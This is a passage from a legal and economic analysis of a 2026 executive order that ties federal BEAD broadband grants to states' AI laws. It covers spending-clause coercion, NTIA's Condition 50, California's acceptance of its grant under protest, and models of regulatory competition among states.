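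The original pool is nearly 11 percent of West Virginia's general revenue fund, which is about $5.3 billion and pays for much of what the legislature decides each year. The state could cite that figure to make its share look larger, but Roberts compared Medicaid with states' total budgets, and the pool would still be a one-time sum.

For a large state, the remaining BEAD money is a tiny share of the budget. Commerce originally allocated California about $1.86 billion. In November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion for construction, which leaves roughly $460 million. That is about 0.09 percent of California's 2025–26 budget of about $490 billion, which included some $170 billion in federal funds.

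The same measure applies to the Senate's 2025 text. Cruz read it to mean that a state refusing the AI condition would lose only its share of the new $500 million, while Cantwell read it as putting the state's whole BEAD award at risk. The table assumes Commerce would have divided the new money among states in the same proportions as the old.

| Money at risk | Amount | Share of one year's budget | Yearly share over five years |
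|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia: non-deployment funds | $570 million | 2.8% | 0.56% |
| West Virginia: share of the new $500 million | $14 million | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| West Virginia: whole BEAD award | $1.21 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| California: non-deployment funds | $460 million | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| California: share of the new $500 million | $22 million | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| California: whole BEAD award | $1.86 billion | 0.4% | 0.08% |

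West Virginia's whole award is the only sum here that a court might find coercive. On Cantwell's reading, the Senate text would also have been structured like the Medicaid expansion, because a state that did not want the new money would have lost its old grant. But even if a court treated West Virginia's whole award as one year's money, the sum would have been well under a tenth of the state's budget. California's whole award is a smaller share of its budget than the highway money in *Dole* was of South Dakota's.

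The final Senate draft is easier to defend on this point because it would have let states that refused keep their existing grants, as Roberts's remedy did for Medicaid. A state that accepted would still have risked its whole award for a very small payment, but it would have chosen to do so.

### Money already promised

Phillips Lytle's *Executive Order Issued to Restrict State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the order's funding threat "nearly identical" to the one in *NFIB*. That goes too far given the sums involved, but there are some real similarities. The condition would apply to money that states were already counting on, and a condition about chatbots or frontier models looks like a change in kind for a broadband program. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the coercion limit in terms that favor the states here, saying that Congress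 may not attach "a new kind of requirement" to existing funding that a state has come to rely on.

That summary leaves out the amount of money at stake, which mattered in *NFIB*. Congress added the drinking-age condition in *Dole* to existing highway programs, and the Court upheld it because the penalty was mild. States also depend less on the remaining BEAD money than they did on Medicaid. A state that lost its Medicaid money would have had to stop paying for treatment that people were already getting or find billions of dollars every year. A state that loses its non-deployment funds has to cancel projects that mostly haven't started, or pay for them itself. This is a real loss, especially in rural areas, but the state can continue to provide its existing services.

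The joint dissent's approach doesn't help the states much either. Those four justices thought it important that Congress had no plan for states that refused to expand Medicaid, but the BEAD statute's provisions on local applicants and unused money suggest that Congress thought a state might refuse.

States can point out that even small sums change what governments do. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported that California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD funding over the objections of consumer advocates and telecom lawyers, who feared the terms would effectively nullify its net neutrality law. That money is about 0.3 percent of the state's annual budget. But *Dole* rejected the argument that a condition is coercive because it succeeds in changing what a state does, and California still says it wants to enforce its law. A governor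 may find it politically very hard to turn down money for rural internet service even when a court would say the state was free to do so.

### Threatening many grants together

Section 5(b) of the executive order gives the states a better argument, because it requires every agency to consider adding AI conditions to its discretionary grants. A state might lose research funding from one agency, transportation money from another and policing grants from a third. A court that looked at each condition separately might find every one mild.

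There is good reason to add up the grants, because a state cannot enforce its AI law for one grant and suspend it for another. A single decision about the law would determine whether the state could get any of the money. All the conditions would also come from one order. The trial courts in New York and California considered the combined effect of threats to many grants, and a judge who followed them would probably do the same here.

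Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue that courts should distinguish conditions the executive imposes from those Congress writes into statutes. The distinction seems especially relevant to a threat spread across many programs. Congress would have to amend each statute or pass a general law, whereas a president can direct all the agencies at once and change the terms a year later.

The administration can reply that a state would lose only the grants whose terms it refused. In *NFIB*, refusing one program put another program's money at risk. Under section 5(b), refusing a research grant's AI condition would not affect the state's highway money unless the highway grant had such a condition too. Extra points in grant competitions would put even less pressure on states. The Ninth Circuit thought the scoring system for policing grants at most encouraged applicants to adopt federal priorities.

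Even if a court adds the grants together, they would have to total about $49 billion a year to reach a tenth of California's budget. That is 29 percent of all the federal money in the budget. Roughly $120 billion of the federal money pays for Medicaid, which is not a discretionary grant and so falls outside section 5(b). Agencies would have to threaten almost all of the remaining $50 billion. Much of that also reaches the state by formula, for purposes such as schools, highways and cash assistance, so the discretionary grants could not total a tenth of the budget.

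For West Virginia, a tenth of the budget is about $2 billion a year. The BEAD pool would supply only $114 million a year if the state spent it over five years, so agencies would need to put another $1.9 billion a year at risk. Medicaid is also unusually large. In the 2012 case, the states told the Supreme Court that it made up 40 percent of all the federal funds they received, according to the Congressional Research Service. Matching that amount would have taken two-thirds of the states' other federal funds.

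A court could find coercion below 10 percent, since Roberts declined to set a minimum. A combined threat to 5 or 6 percent of a state's budget every year, with conditions unrelated to most of the programs, would seriously test the doctrine. The agencies have announced nothing close to that. Until they identify the grants, a state cannot easily show how much it would lose, which makes a coercion claim against section 5(b) difficult to bring as well as to win.

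### Whether coercion would decide a case

McGrail expects courts to decide a case about the BEAD condition on statutory grounds, and the budget shares support that view. Judges also tend to avoid constitutional questions when they can rule on narrower grounds. In August 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled on the housing and transportation conditions without deciding the constitutional claims.

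If the BEAD statute's limits on judicial review closed that route, states would still do better to argue lack of notice than coercion. The notice argument doesn't depend on the size of the grant, so California could make it as easily as West Virginia. A coercion claim would seriously threaten the administration only if the administration moved beyond broadband and put large recurring grants at risk, such as those for highways or schools.

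## How states respond while the law is unsettled

A state that expects to win in court may still give up its AI law, because it cannot spend the money while it waits for a ruling. Just before the president signed the executive order, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission who now advises investors, said states had a "material chance" of overturning it, but he thought some might not fight because they wanted the funds sooner. Sean Conway, the former NTIA general counsel, agreed, telling Broadband Breakfast that states have usually accepted program requirements they dislike but can tolerate.

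### A state's decision in numbers

Suppose a state has an AI law that NTIA might hold against it. The state's expected loss from keeping the law is roughly:

expected loss = *p* × *A* × [(1 − *w*) + *w* × *d*]

Here *p* is the chance that NTIA withholds the money, *A* is the amount, and *w* is the chance that a court later restores it. The share of the money's value that the state loses by waiting is *d*, since building costs rise and residents go without the service. The state is better off keeping its law if it values the law more than the expected loss. The formula leaves out legal fees because they are small compared with these sums.

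The table compares a small rural state with a large rich one. Its numbers are illustrative. The probabilities are guesses, but the dollar amounts are realistic. Nebraska, which has about two million residents, planned to spend only $58.7 million of its $405.3 million allocation on contractors and grant recipients, according to a budget attached to the award terms from NTIA (2025). California's construction plan left $449 million over, according to NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026). The new construction round will reduce the leftover money in both states.

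| Illustrative figures | Small rural state | Large rich state |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2 million | 40 million |
| Money at stake (*A*) | $300 million | $450 million |
| Chance that NTIA withholds it (*p*) | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a court restores it (*w*) | 60% | 60% |
| Value lost by waiting (*d*) | 15% | 15% |
| Expected loss from keeping the law | $59 million | $88 million |
| Expected loss per resident | $29 | $2 |
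| Value of the law at $10 per resident | $20 million | $400 million |
| Better choice | Give up the law | Keep the law |

The two states risk similar amounts of money, but the large state's law protects twenty times as many people. If residents of both states value the law equally, only the small state has a reason to give up its law.

Delay alone can lead a state to drop its law, even if the condition is sure to fail in court. Suppose the small state is certain that NTIA will withhold the money and that a court will restore it. Waiting would still cost the state $45 million, more than twice what its law is worth, so it would drop the law. The large state would lose $67.5 million by waiting but would keep its law.

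The small state's decision also depends heavily on whether it believes the threat. If it puts the chance of losing the money at 10 percent, its expected loss falls to about $15 million and it keeps the law. Commerce's missed deadlines have probably made the threat less believable. As long as NTIA holds back every state's leftover money, no state can get its share sooner by repealing an AI law. The incentive to repeal will be much stronger if NTIA starts paying some states and not others.

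A state also has options that the formula leaves out. It could lobby Commerce to define "onerous" narrowly, which Levin expected many states to do. It could also keep its law until Commerce publishes the list, and repeal the law only if it is listed. Waiting would risk little if repeal restored the state's eligibility, as it presumably would.

### Poorer states and richer ones

Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), two researchers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, made a similar argument against the Senate's 2025 moratorium in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. They noted that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to turn it down. By their figures, New York's $664.6 million BEAD award and California's larger one were each less than 1 percent of the state's annual budget.

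The moratorium's supporters mostly wanted to stop California and New York from setting AI rules for the whole country. Cochrane and Fitzhenry thought it would do the opposite, because Utah, Florida and Tennessee would stop regulating AI to protect their grants, leaving companies to follow California's and New York's rules.

The argument also applies to the executive order, and the illustrative figures support it. A small state may have even less reason to risk its grant if California already requires developers to publish safety frameworks, because the small state's residents benefit from those rules anyway. But a state that can afford to refuse a grant may still accept it. When NTIA told California to stop enforcing some of its internet laws in return for a BEAD grant, the state took the grant.

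### Condition 50

NTIA revised the general terms of BEAD awards on 18 November 2025, three weeks before the executive order. The new term 50, usually called Condition 50, requires each state to commit not to enforce two kinds of law against internet providers that receive BEAD money. The first kind regulates the "rates, terms, and conditions" of broadband service, directly or indirectly. The second imposes net neutrality or similar "utility-style" rules. Net neutrality rules bar providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps, or charging them for faster delivery.

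The commitment covers a provider and its affiliates everywhere in the state, including areas BEAD does not fund. It lasts as long as any of the provider's grants is in its construction period or its "federal interest period". For most networks, the federal interest period runs for ten years after the year the grant closes out, so a grant that closes out in 2030 would bind the state until the end of 2040. NTIA's amended award to Iowa also runs until the end of 2040.

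NTIA bases the condition on its power to issue guidance needed to ensure states carry out BEAD projects in a "timely and effective manner". It argues that price rules and net neutrality rules raise providers' costs and discourage investment, and cites, among other research, a study linking net neutrality rules to lower fiber investment in developed countries. It extends the condition to places outside the program because costs there could also weaken a provider's finances and lead it to default on its BEAD projects.

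A third reason is weaker. NTIA says that letting states regulate broadband prices would contradict what Congress intended, because the BEAD statute doesn't authorize NTIA itself to regulate them. But a limit on NTIA's power doesn't take power away from states.

Providers can enforce the commitment themselves. States must copy a clause word for word into every contract with a provider, which gives the provider a contractual right to resist enforcement. In May 2026, NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) advised providers not to sign a contract without the clause and to report any state that left it out, which would put the state's award at risk. The contracts could also make the condition hard to undo, because if a later administration dropped Condition 50, providers could argue that their contracts with the states still held.

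For California the condition covers a large part of the market. Van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, calculated that about 69 percent of the state's grant would go to five national providers: Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX. She is a law professor at Stanford and a longtime supporter of net neutrality. She listed three kinds of protection that the state could no longer enforce against these companies:

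- **Prices.** When Verizon bought Frontier, California required the merged company to offer a $20 monthly plan to people with low incomes. An estimated 5.8 million households qualify.
- **Net neutrality.** After California's law took effect, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits.
- **Public safety.** In 2018 Verizon slowed the mobile connection of a fire crew fighting what was then the largest wildfire in the state's history. California passed a law the next year against slowing emergency workers' connections.

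Condition 50 would also cover laws California has not yet passed, so the state could not respond to new practices by these companies for well over a decade.

### California takes the grant

NTIA offered California about $1.4 billion on 31 August 2026 to connect some 270,000 homes and businesses. The state had until 1 November to accept (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). Van Schewick urged Governor Gavin Newsom to challenge the funding condition in court first and take the money once the condition was gone.

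California instead accepted the grant and objected to its terms in the same letter, dated 2 November, from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). The commission reserved the right to bring legal challenges and said it could not waive its duties under state law or bind other California authorities that enforce the law. It would sign contracts with providers only if the disagreements were resolved.

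NTIA replied that the award terms were "the entire agreement" and that the letter was not part of it. Neenan reported on 5 November that the administration was not giving California's concerns much weight. California does not appear to have sued since.

The grant looks like a poor bargain if the state actually stops enforcing its laws. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reports an estimate from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. That is an upper estimate from an opponent of the condition, but even a tenth of it would exceed the grant.

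California may have had several reasons for accepting anyway. The benefits of the grant are immediate and easy to see, while the costs would be spread across millions of customers over 14 years. The state also faced a deadline. And it may not expect to pay the full cost, because it hopes to keep both the money and its laws.

New York has the most direct conflict with Condition 50. In August 2025 it was the only state with a law regulating broadband prices for low-income households, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA* (2025). The law requires providers with more than 20,000 customers to offer those households a basic plan for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. It has survived the industry's court challenges. Johnson describes California as the last state to accept BEAD money, so New York must have accepted its award earlier. Little public evidence shows whether New York now enforces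 the price limits against providers that receive BEAD grants.

### Accepting under protest

According to The Dispute Index, van Schewick told the technology news site Ars Technica that California's letter may help in a later lawsuit but doesn't change what the state agreed to. The letter's effect would depend on which legal claim the state brought.

A state that accepts Condition 50 should still be able to claim that NTIA had no authority to impose it. In *New York v. United States*, the government argued that New York could not challenge the 1985 radioactive waste law because state officials had supported it. Justice O'Connor answered that state officials cannot consent to an expansion of Congress's constitutional powers. By the same reasoning, a state's signature should not give an agency a power that Congress never granted it.

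The government could still argue that California gave up its objections by taking the money. Courts have sometimes refused to let people challenge a law after accepting its benefits. Justice Louis Brandeis included this rule in his 1936 list of reasons to avoid constitutional questions. The letter is most useful against this argument because it shows that California never dropped its objections.

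Acceptance does more to weaken a claim about notice. Condition 50 had been in writing for almost a year, and the state's letter discusses it, so California can't easily say that it didn't know about it. The state can still argue that NTIA added the term years after it joined the program, and it can dispute what the vaguer parts cover. For instance, a law against slowing firefighters' connections may or may not regulate the "terms and conditions" of broadband service, and courts tend to read unclear grant terms in the state's favor.

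The letter also doesn't give California quick access to the money. The state says it won't sign provider contracts until it settles its disagreements with NTIA, and NTIA insists that every contract include the disputed clause. California has kept its award for now, but it faces delays because providers can't start building with BEAD money until they have contracts.

If California signed the contracts and later enforced its net neutrality law against Comcast, the company could cite the clause as a defense. NTIA could also try to terminate the award. California's suit to recover the money might then belong in the Court of Federal Claims, whereas a suit filed before it accepted the award would more likely have stayed in district court.

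States could respond to some AI conditions in the same way, by signing a non-enforcement agreement under section 5(b) of the executive order while reserving their objections. They could not do so under section 5(a), because an ineligible state would have no award to accept under protest.

### Bills that changed under federal pressure

The best-documented case of a BEAD threat stopping a state bill also concerns broadband prices. In 2025 Tasha Boerner, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced a bill requiring internet providers to offer low-income households a $15 monthly plan. She later withdrew the bill, saying it put $1.86 billion in federal broadband money at risk. According to Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California*, she said NTIA had confirmed in a call that "explicit or implicit rate regulation would disqualify a state".

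NTIA's written guidance supports Boerner's account. Community Networks' *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains* quotes a warning that NTIA would reject a state's final proposal if the state set the price of the low-cost plan that BEAD providers must offer. But internet providers had also been pressing Boerner to change or drop the bill, and she had already weakened it, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *California Won't Force ISPs To Offer $15 Broadband*. The federal threat gave her a reason to withdraw the bill, though it may not have been the only one. California's entire BEAD allocation was at stake, about four times what the state has left over from its construction plan.

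There is no comparable evidence for any AI bill. The nearest case is in Utah, where the White House opposed an AI transparency bill in early 2026. Utah's legislators had some reason to worry about their state's BEAD money. But Republican legislators might also drop a bill because they agree with the president or don't want to oppose him. Boerner said publicly that broadband money decided her bill's fate, but no one involved in the Utah bill appears to have said the same.

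Florida provides no clearer evidence that the funding conditions had an effect. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah both criticized the administration's preemption plan on social media when the order came out. Colorado replaced the act that the order singles out, but its governor had already expressed doubts when he signed that act in 2024.

NTIA is not known to have denied any state BEAD money over an AI law. State legislators have mostly kept pursuing AI bills. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June, states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. In Illinois, a bill requiring safety protocols and independent audits from developers of advanced models passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the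 president's threat, calling Illinois "pretty independent".

The same report describes a shift toward narrower bills, such as those on how chatbots interact with children. The order could have caused this shift, since the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But governors had already vetoed or blocked broader bills that they considered too hard on the industry, and child safety is popular in both parties.

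The number of bills is also an imperfect measure of the threat's effect. States might have introduced more bills without the order, and a legislator who decides not to propose one because of the broadband money may never say so. If the threat has discouraged legislation, the effect is probably greatest in small rural states, where a lost grant would cost the most per resident and AI bills attract less national attention.

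## When competition among states weakens or strengthens rules

A legislature may hold back from regulating even when no federal grant is at stake, because it worries about losing business to other states. If Ohio adopts a costly rule and Indiana doesn't, a company deciding where to build may pick Indiana. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether this kind of competition makes rules worse. The answer depends largely on what a firm has to do to escape a rule.

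Causes other than competition can produce the same pattern of laws. Suppose ten states pass similar, fairly weak AI laws within two years. Their legislators may have feared losing AI companies, but they may also have copied another state's bill, or looked at a stricter state's experience and decided that the benefits were too small. The same party may also control all ten legislatures. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) discusses the same problem among countries. Besides economic pressure, it lists officials who copy one another, networks of experts, negotiated agreements and lobbying from abroad.

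What Congress should do depends partly on why state laws are weak. A federal floor would help states that want strict rules but fear that others will undercut them, but it would override the choice of states that passed weak laws because their voters prefer them.

### The race to the bottom as a game

In a simple example, two states each choose between a strict rule and a lax one. Each starts with half of an industry, and that half is worth 2 to the state in jobs and taxes. A strict rule protects the state's residents, which is worth another 1. If only one state is lax, all the firms move there. In each cell, State A's payoff comes first.

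| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B is strict, State A gets 3 by being strict too and 4 by going lax. If State B is lax, State A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by going lax. State A therefore does better by going lax whatever State B does, and the same is true for State B. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that deal with each other for years might cooperate, but fifty would find it much harder.

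The result depends on how many firms would move. Let *f* be the value of a state's firms, *p* the value of protecting its residents, and *m* the share of a strict state's firms that would leave for a lax one. Going lax pays if:

*m* × *f* > *p*

In the table, *f* is 2, *p* is 1 and *m* is 1, so each state does better by going lax. If fewer than half the firms would move, each state does better by staying strict, whatever the other does.

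### Why competition might produce good rules

The more optimistic view begins with Tiebout (1956), who argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal how much they want public goods, such as parks and police, by moving between towns. Economists had argued that no market could reveal this, because each person has a reason to understate what they want and let others pay. In his account, a family that cares about schools picks a town that spends heavily on them, and someone who doesn't care about beaches leaves a town that taxes its residents to pay lifeguards. With enough towns to choose from, people sort themselves into places that offer roughly what they want.

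In his model, Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what each town offers, and live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they live. He also assumed that one town's services don't help or harm its neighbors. He thought the argument applied to states only "with less force", which seems right, since there are only fifty states and moving between them usually means changing jobs. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, found that a rigorous version of the theory works only under very special assumptions that make public goods essentially private.

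Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab applied similar reasoning to competition for firms in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). In their model, each community chooses a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality. More investment raises wages, but attracting it may require lower taxes or dirtier air. They found that if residents are alike and decide by majority vote, competing communities make choices that are best for society as a whole. Each taxes firms only enough to cover the public services they use, and tightens its standard until a further improvement would cost residents more in wages than it is worth to them.

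This result depends on the tax. Suppose a clean-air standard is worth $50 million a year to a state's residents and would cost them $40 million in wages. The state should adopt the standard, and in the model it does. But suppose the standard would also drive away factories that pay $15 million more in tax than they cost the state in services. The standard would then cost the state $55 million, so the state rejects it, even though the country doesn't lose the $15 million, which the factories pay elsewhere. Subsidies have the opposite effect. A state that pays firms to stay saves money when some of them leave, so it may adopt standards that are too strict.

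In the game, a state that wins a firm gains much more than it gives up, whereas in the model, the last bit of investment a state attracts is worth no more to its residents than what they give up for it. The state in the model therefore has no reason to accept dirtier air to attract that investment.

The law professor Richard Revesz used the model in 1992 to attack the standard case for federal environmental law. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restates the argument and answers his critics. He compares states to sellers of a good, the right to locate within their borders, and asks why competition should be bad for this good when it is good for most others. He accepts that real competition can go wrong, but says it can make rules either too lax or too strict. A firm powerful enough to bargain with states will extract rules that are too lax, a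 problem that a federal floor helps with. But a state that firms badly need to be in can impose rules that are too strict, which calls for a ceiling instead.

Revesz also argues that a floor may only shift the competition to other policies. States that can't offer lax pollution rules can offer lax workplace rules or lower taxes, which leave less money for schools and roads. In the game, a floor would raise both states from 2 to 3, but if each then gave away 1 in tax breaks, both would be back at 2. By this logic, Congress would have to take over all regulation and taxation to stop the race.

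### Replies to the optimists

Harm that crosses borders is the least controversial exception. A state whose pollution blows into the next one gets all the jobs and only some of the damage, so it will regulate too little even if no firm can move. Revesz concedes that this is a compelling reason for federal rules, provided they target the harm that crosses the border. In a later review of the debate, Oates also said the central government should set standards for "national" pollutants. The exception could be large for AI, because if a model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack, most victims would probably live outside the state where the developer trained it.

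Kirsten Engel, another law professor, rejected the assumption that states compete like small firms in a perfect market. In *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Engel (1997) concluded that there is a race to the bottom and that it justifies federal environmental law on efficiency grounds, though she would prefer that groups of states set standards for their regions. She argued in part that states relax standards to attract firms whose decisions barely depend on them, so the states give up environmental quality for almost nothing. In terms of the formula, officials act on their estimate of *m*, which may be much too high.

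Revesz replies that a small effect on firms' decisions may still be worth having, and that a state relaxing its rules may have started with rules that were too strict. Both are possible, but neither shows that officials judge the effect correctly. A company asking for a weaker rule has an incentive to exaggerate how willing it is to leave, and a legislature can't easily check the claim.

Officials may also value jobs more than their voters do, since a governor can point to a new factory before the next election, while a disease it causes may take decades to appear. Industries are also usually better organized than the people a rule protects. Peter Swire treats the idea that national politics protects the environment better than state politics does as a justification for federal rules separate from the race to the bottom. Revesz answers that companies lobby in Washington too. Justifying a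 federal rule on this ground requires showing that the bias is worse in state capitals, and Swire acknowledged that he had not made that comparison in detail.

The claim that floors only shift competition to other areas seems too strong. Another critic, Daniel Esty, argued that states do less damage when they compete over things whose costs and benefits people can easily compare. Revesz correctly objected that uncertainty doesn't always make a race worse. But voters can see the price of a tax break in the state budget, and a later legislature can repeal it, while they may not learn of the harm from a weak safety rule until after an accident. States also already compete over taxes, so a floor may not make them compete much harder.

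### What triggers the law

These arguments mostly concern factories, which a firm can move at some cost. Other rules are much easier or much harder to escape, depending on what brings a firm under them. A state that wanted AI developers to publish safety frameworks could write the duty in three ways:

- It could cover developers chartered in the state. A developer could then escape by filing papers to become, say, a Nevada corporation, without moving a single employee or losing a customer.
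- It could cover developers that train models in the state. A developer would have to train them elsewhere, which might be cheap if it rents computing power and very expensive if it has built its own data center.
- It could cover any developer that offers models to the state's residents. Moving wouldn't help, because this is a market-access rule, and the developer could escape it only by giving up those customers.

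With a charter rule, *m* can be close to 1. Vogel and Kagan use the name "Delaware effect" for the resulting race, after the state that attracted the most corporations. A chartering state gains mainly fees instead of factories, so *f* is smaller too, but *p* may be smaller still if most of the people the rule protects live in other states. With a production rule, *m* depends on the industry. With a market-access rule, it should be close to zero, and the game changes completely:

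| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A strict | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| State A lax | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

The firms stay where they are, so each state keeps its benefit of 2 whether its rule is strict or lax. A strict rule adds 1, so both states choose one. A state chooses a lax rule only if its residents don't think the protection is worth having.

In practice *m* may not be exactly zero. A company that dislikes a market-access rule can threaten to open its next office in another state. This threat is less believable than a threat to move a factory to escape a production rule, because the company would pay to move and still be subject to the market-access rule. It could still move to punish the state or discourage others, and a governor may not want to take that risk.

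### The firm's choice

The market-access table assumes that firms keep selling in the strict state. A firm will do so if its profit from the state's customers exceeds the cost of complying. It must also decide whether to follow the strict rule only in that state or everywhere.

Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year nationwide. It earns $36 million of that in a state with 12 percent of its customers, roughly California's share of the US population, and $0.6 million in a small state with 0.2 percent. If a state requires the developer to publish a safety framework and report incidents, complying costs $5 million a year. The developer could maintain a separate version for that state for another $8 million, or follow the rule nationwide, which costs another $3 million in delays and lost sales. These figures are illustrative, and each column assumes that only that state has the rule.

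| Yearly gain from serving the state | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | $0 | $0 |
| Comply with a separate version | $23 million | −$12.4 million |
| Comply nationwide | $28 million | −$7.4 million |

The developer follows the large state's law nationwide but withdraws from the small state if that state acts alone. A state acting alone needs about 2.7 percent of the developer's customers to make compliance worthwhile. But once the developer complies with the large state's law, the small state can pass an identical one at almost no extra cost to the developer.

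If the rule banned a popular feature and following it nationwide cost $20 million in lost sales, the developer would keep two versions, and people in other states would see no change. A rule's effect on other states therefore depends largely on whether a firm can treat one state's customers differently. A firm can easily show a warning only to users in one state, but a safety test before release covers the model that everyone uses.

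David Vogel called the spread of strict rules through markets the "California effect" in a 1995 book on trade. Vogel and Kagan explain that the effect has a commercial stage and a political one. A firm that has changed its products for a strict market saves money if it can sell the same products at home. It may then lobby its own government to adopt the strict rule, which would also burden competitors that have not adapted. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence from developing countries' car exports that is consistent with the theory.

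Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the idea to the European Union, whose rules many companies follow worldwide. Her later article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions:

1. The market is large enough that firms won't abandon it.
2. The government has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish violations.
3. It prefers stricter rules than other governments do.
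4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
5. Firms find it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets.

A strict market's influence on a firm depends on how much the firm sells there. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them. It changed the behavior of Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none there. If one market is stricter on testing and another on disclosure, a firm that sells the same product in both may follow the stricter rule on each, and so meet a higher overall standard than either government set.

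Governments with large markets don't always prefer strict rules. Vogel and Kagan note that rich countries may favor lenient rules in fields such as finance, partly because their own companies are powerful, and may then export those rules. A state that is home to many AI companies has both a large market and an influential industry, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it will lead other states to adopt stricter rules.

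### Floors, ceilings and funding conditions

Federal measures affect the two games very differently. In the table, the floor is at the strict level, the ceiling is at the lax level, and the funding condition withholds money worth 1.5 from any state with a strict rule.

| Federal measure | Rule that firms escape by moving | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both lax: 2, 2 | Both strict: 3, 3 |
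| Floor | Both strict: 3, 3 | Both strict: 3, 3 |
| Ceiling | Both lax: 2, 2 | Both lax: 2, 2 |
| Funding condition | Both lax: 2, 2 | Both lax: 2, 2 |

A floor helps most where states would otherwise undercut one another. Under a market-access rule, these two states don't need a floor, but one would still protect people in states that are too small to make firms comply or whose legislatures don't want a strict rule.

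By these numbers, a ceiling does the most harm where states have no reason to race. But the numbers don't include effects on people in other states. If the large state's rule leads a developer to delay a product nationwide, customers in Texas also have to wait, though they have no vote on the rule. The large state can therefore regulate too much, which is Revesz's case for ceilings. He also thinks national uniformity makes more sense for products than for production methods, because differing product standards can divide a national market. This is the best theoretical argument for preempting state AI laws, and it is strongest against the market-access rules that states have the least reason to weaken. It supports a ceiling near the level of regulation the country as a whole would choose, but not a ceiling with no federal rule beneath it.

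A funding condition leaves states free to choose but changes what each choice is worth. Under a market-access rule, a strict state gets 1 more than a lax one, so the threat of losing 1.5 in federal money would make it go lax. The condition then gives states an incentive to weaken their rules, which competition for firms did not. A condition can also reward strictness, as the one in *Dole* did. In the original race, a state gains 1 by going lax, so a grant to strict states worth more than 1 would stop it.

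Large states can better afford to refuse the money, so a funding condition may reduce the number of strict states without much changing how companies behave. The effect on companies would be large only if the condition led the largest states to loosen their rules.

### What the evidence can test

A completed race to the bottom should leave states with nearly identical rules, because any state with a stricter rule would keep losing firms. Lasting differences are therefore evidence against the theory, though similar laws don't prove it. Milder competition might only slow states down as they tighten their rules. That effect is harder to detect because no one can observe the rules states would have passed if they weren't worried about losing business.

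The theory does make several predictions that the record can support or contradict:

- Charter rules should drift toward what the people who choose the charter want. If managers choose, the rules should favor managers unless investors can make them pay for it.
- Production rules should weaken most in industries that can move cheaply and for which compliance is a large expense. Where compliance costs little, few firms should relocate, though officials may weaken rules anyway.
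- Large states should be able to keep strict market-access rules without losing many sellers. Firms should extend those rules to other states when separate versions are expensive, and smaller states should copy them.
- If Revesz is right about floors, states should offer firms larger tax breaks or weaker rules of other kinds after Congress sets one.

Looking at which states a state responds to helps distinguish competition from other explanations. A state competing for firms should react to the states that could take those firms, whichever party runs them, while a state following its party should react to other states the party controls, even if they have no such industry. Officials' motives are also evidence. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* distinguishes how states behave from what their regulators believe, and examines whether regulators think as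 the theory predicts. A legislator weakening a bill after a company threatens to leave is better evidence of competition than many states passing similar statutes, though the threat may also be a convenient excuse for the legislator.

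## Evidence from corporate chartering

Companies can escape a state's corporate law more easily than almost any other kind of rule. An American company may incorporate in any state, including one where it has no office or customers. Under the internal affairs doctrine, that state's law governs relations among the company's managers and shareholders wherever the company does business. ExxonMobil, for example, had its headquarters in Texas from 1989 but remained a New Jersey corporation until July 2026. New Jersey law determined its directors' duties to shareholders, but at its refineries the company had to follow the pollution and labor laws of the states where they were located.

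A company usually needs only a shareholder vote and some paperwork to move its charter to another state. Chartering therefore comes closer than any other field to the game in which every firm can leave.

### What Delaware earns

Delaware has led the market for corporate charters for about a century. Of the 4,297 public companies in ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, 62.5 percent are incorporated in Delaware, 5.3 percent in Nevada, and 1.1 percent in Texas.

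Delaware collected $1.32 billion in corporate franchise tax in fiscal 2025, according to DEFAC (2026), the council that forecasts the state's revenue. That is about $3,300 for each of the state's roughly 400,000 households. Limited liability companies and partnerships paid another $522 million. Spotlight Delaware's *Part 2 of the Delaware Civics 101 Series* (2026) puts corporate franchise taxes and fees at about 29 percent of the general fund, which pays for schools, police and courts.

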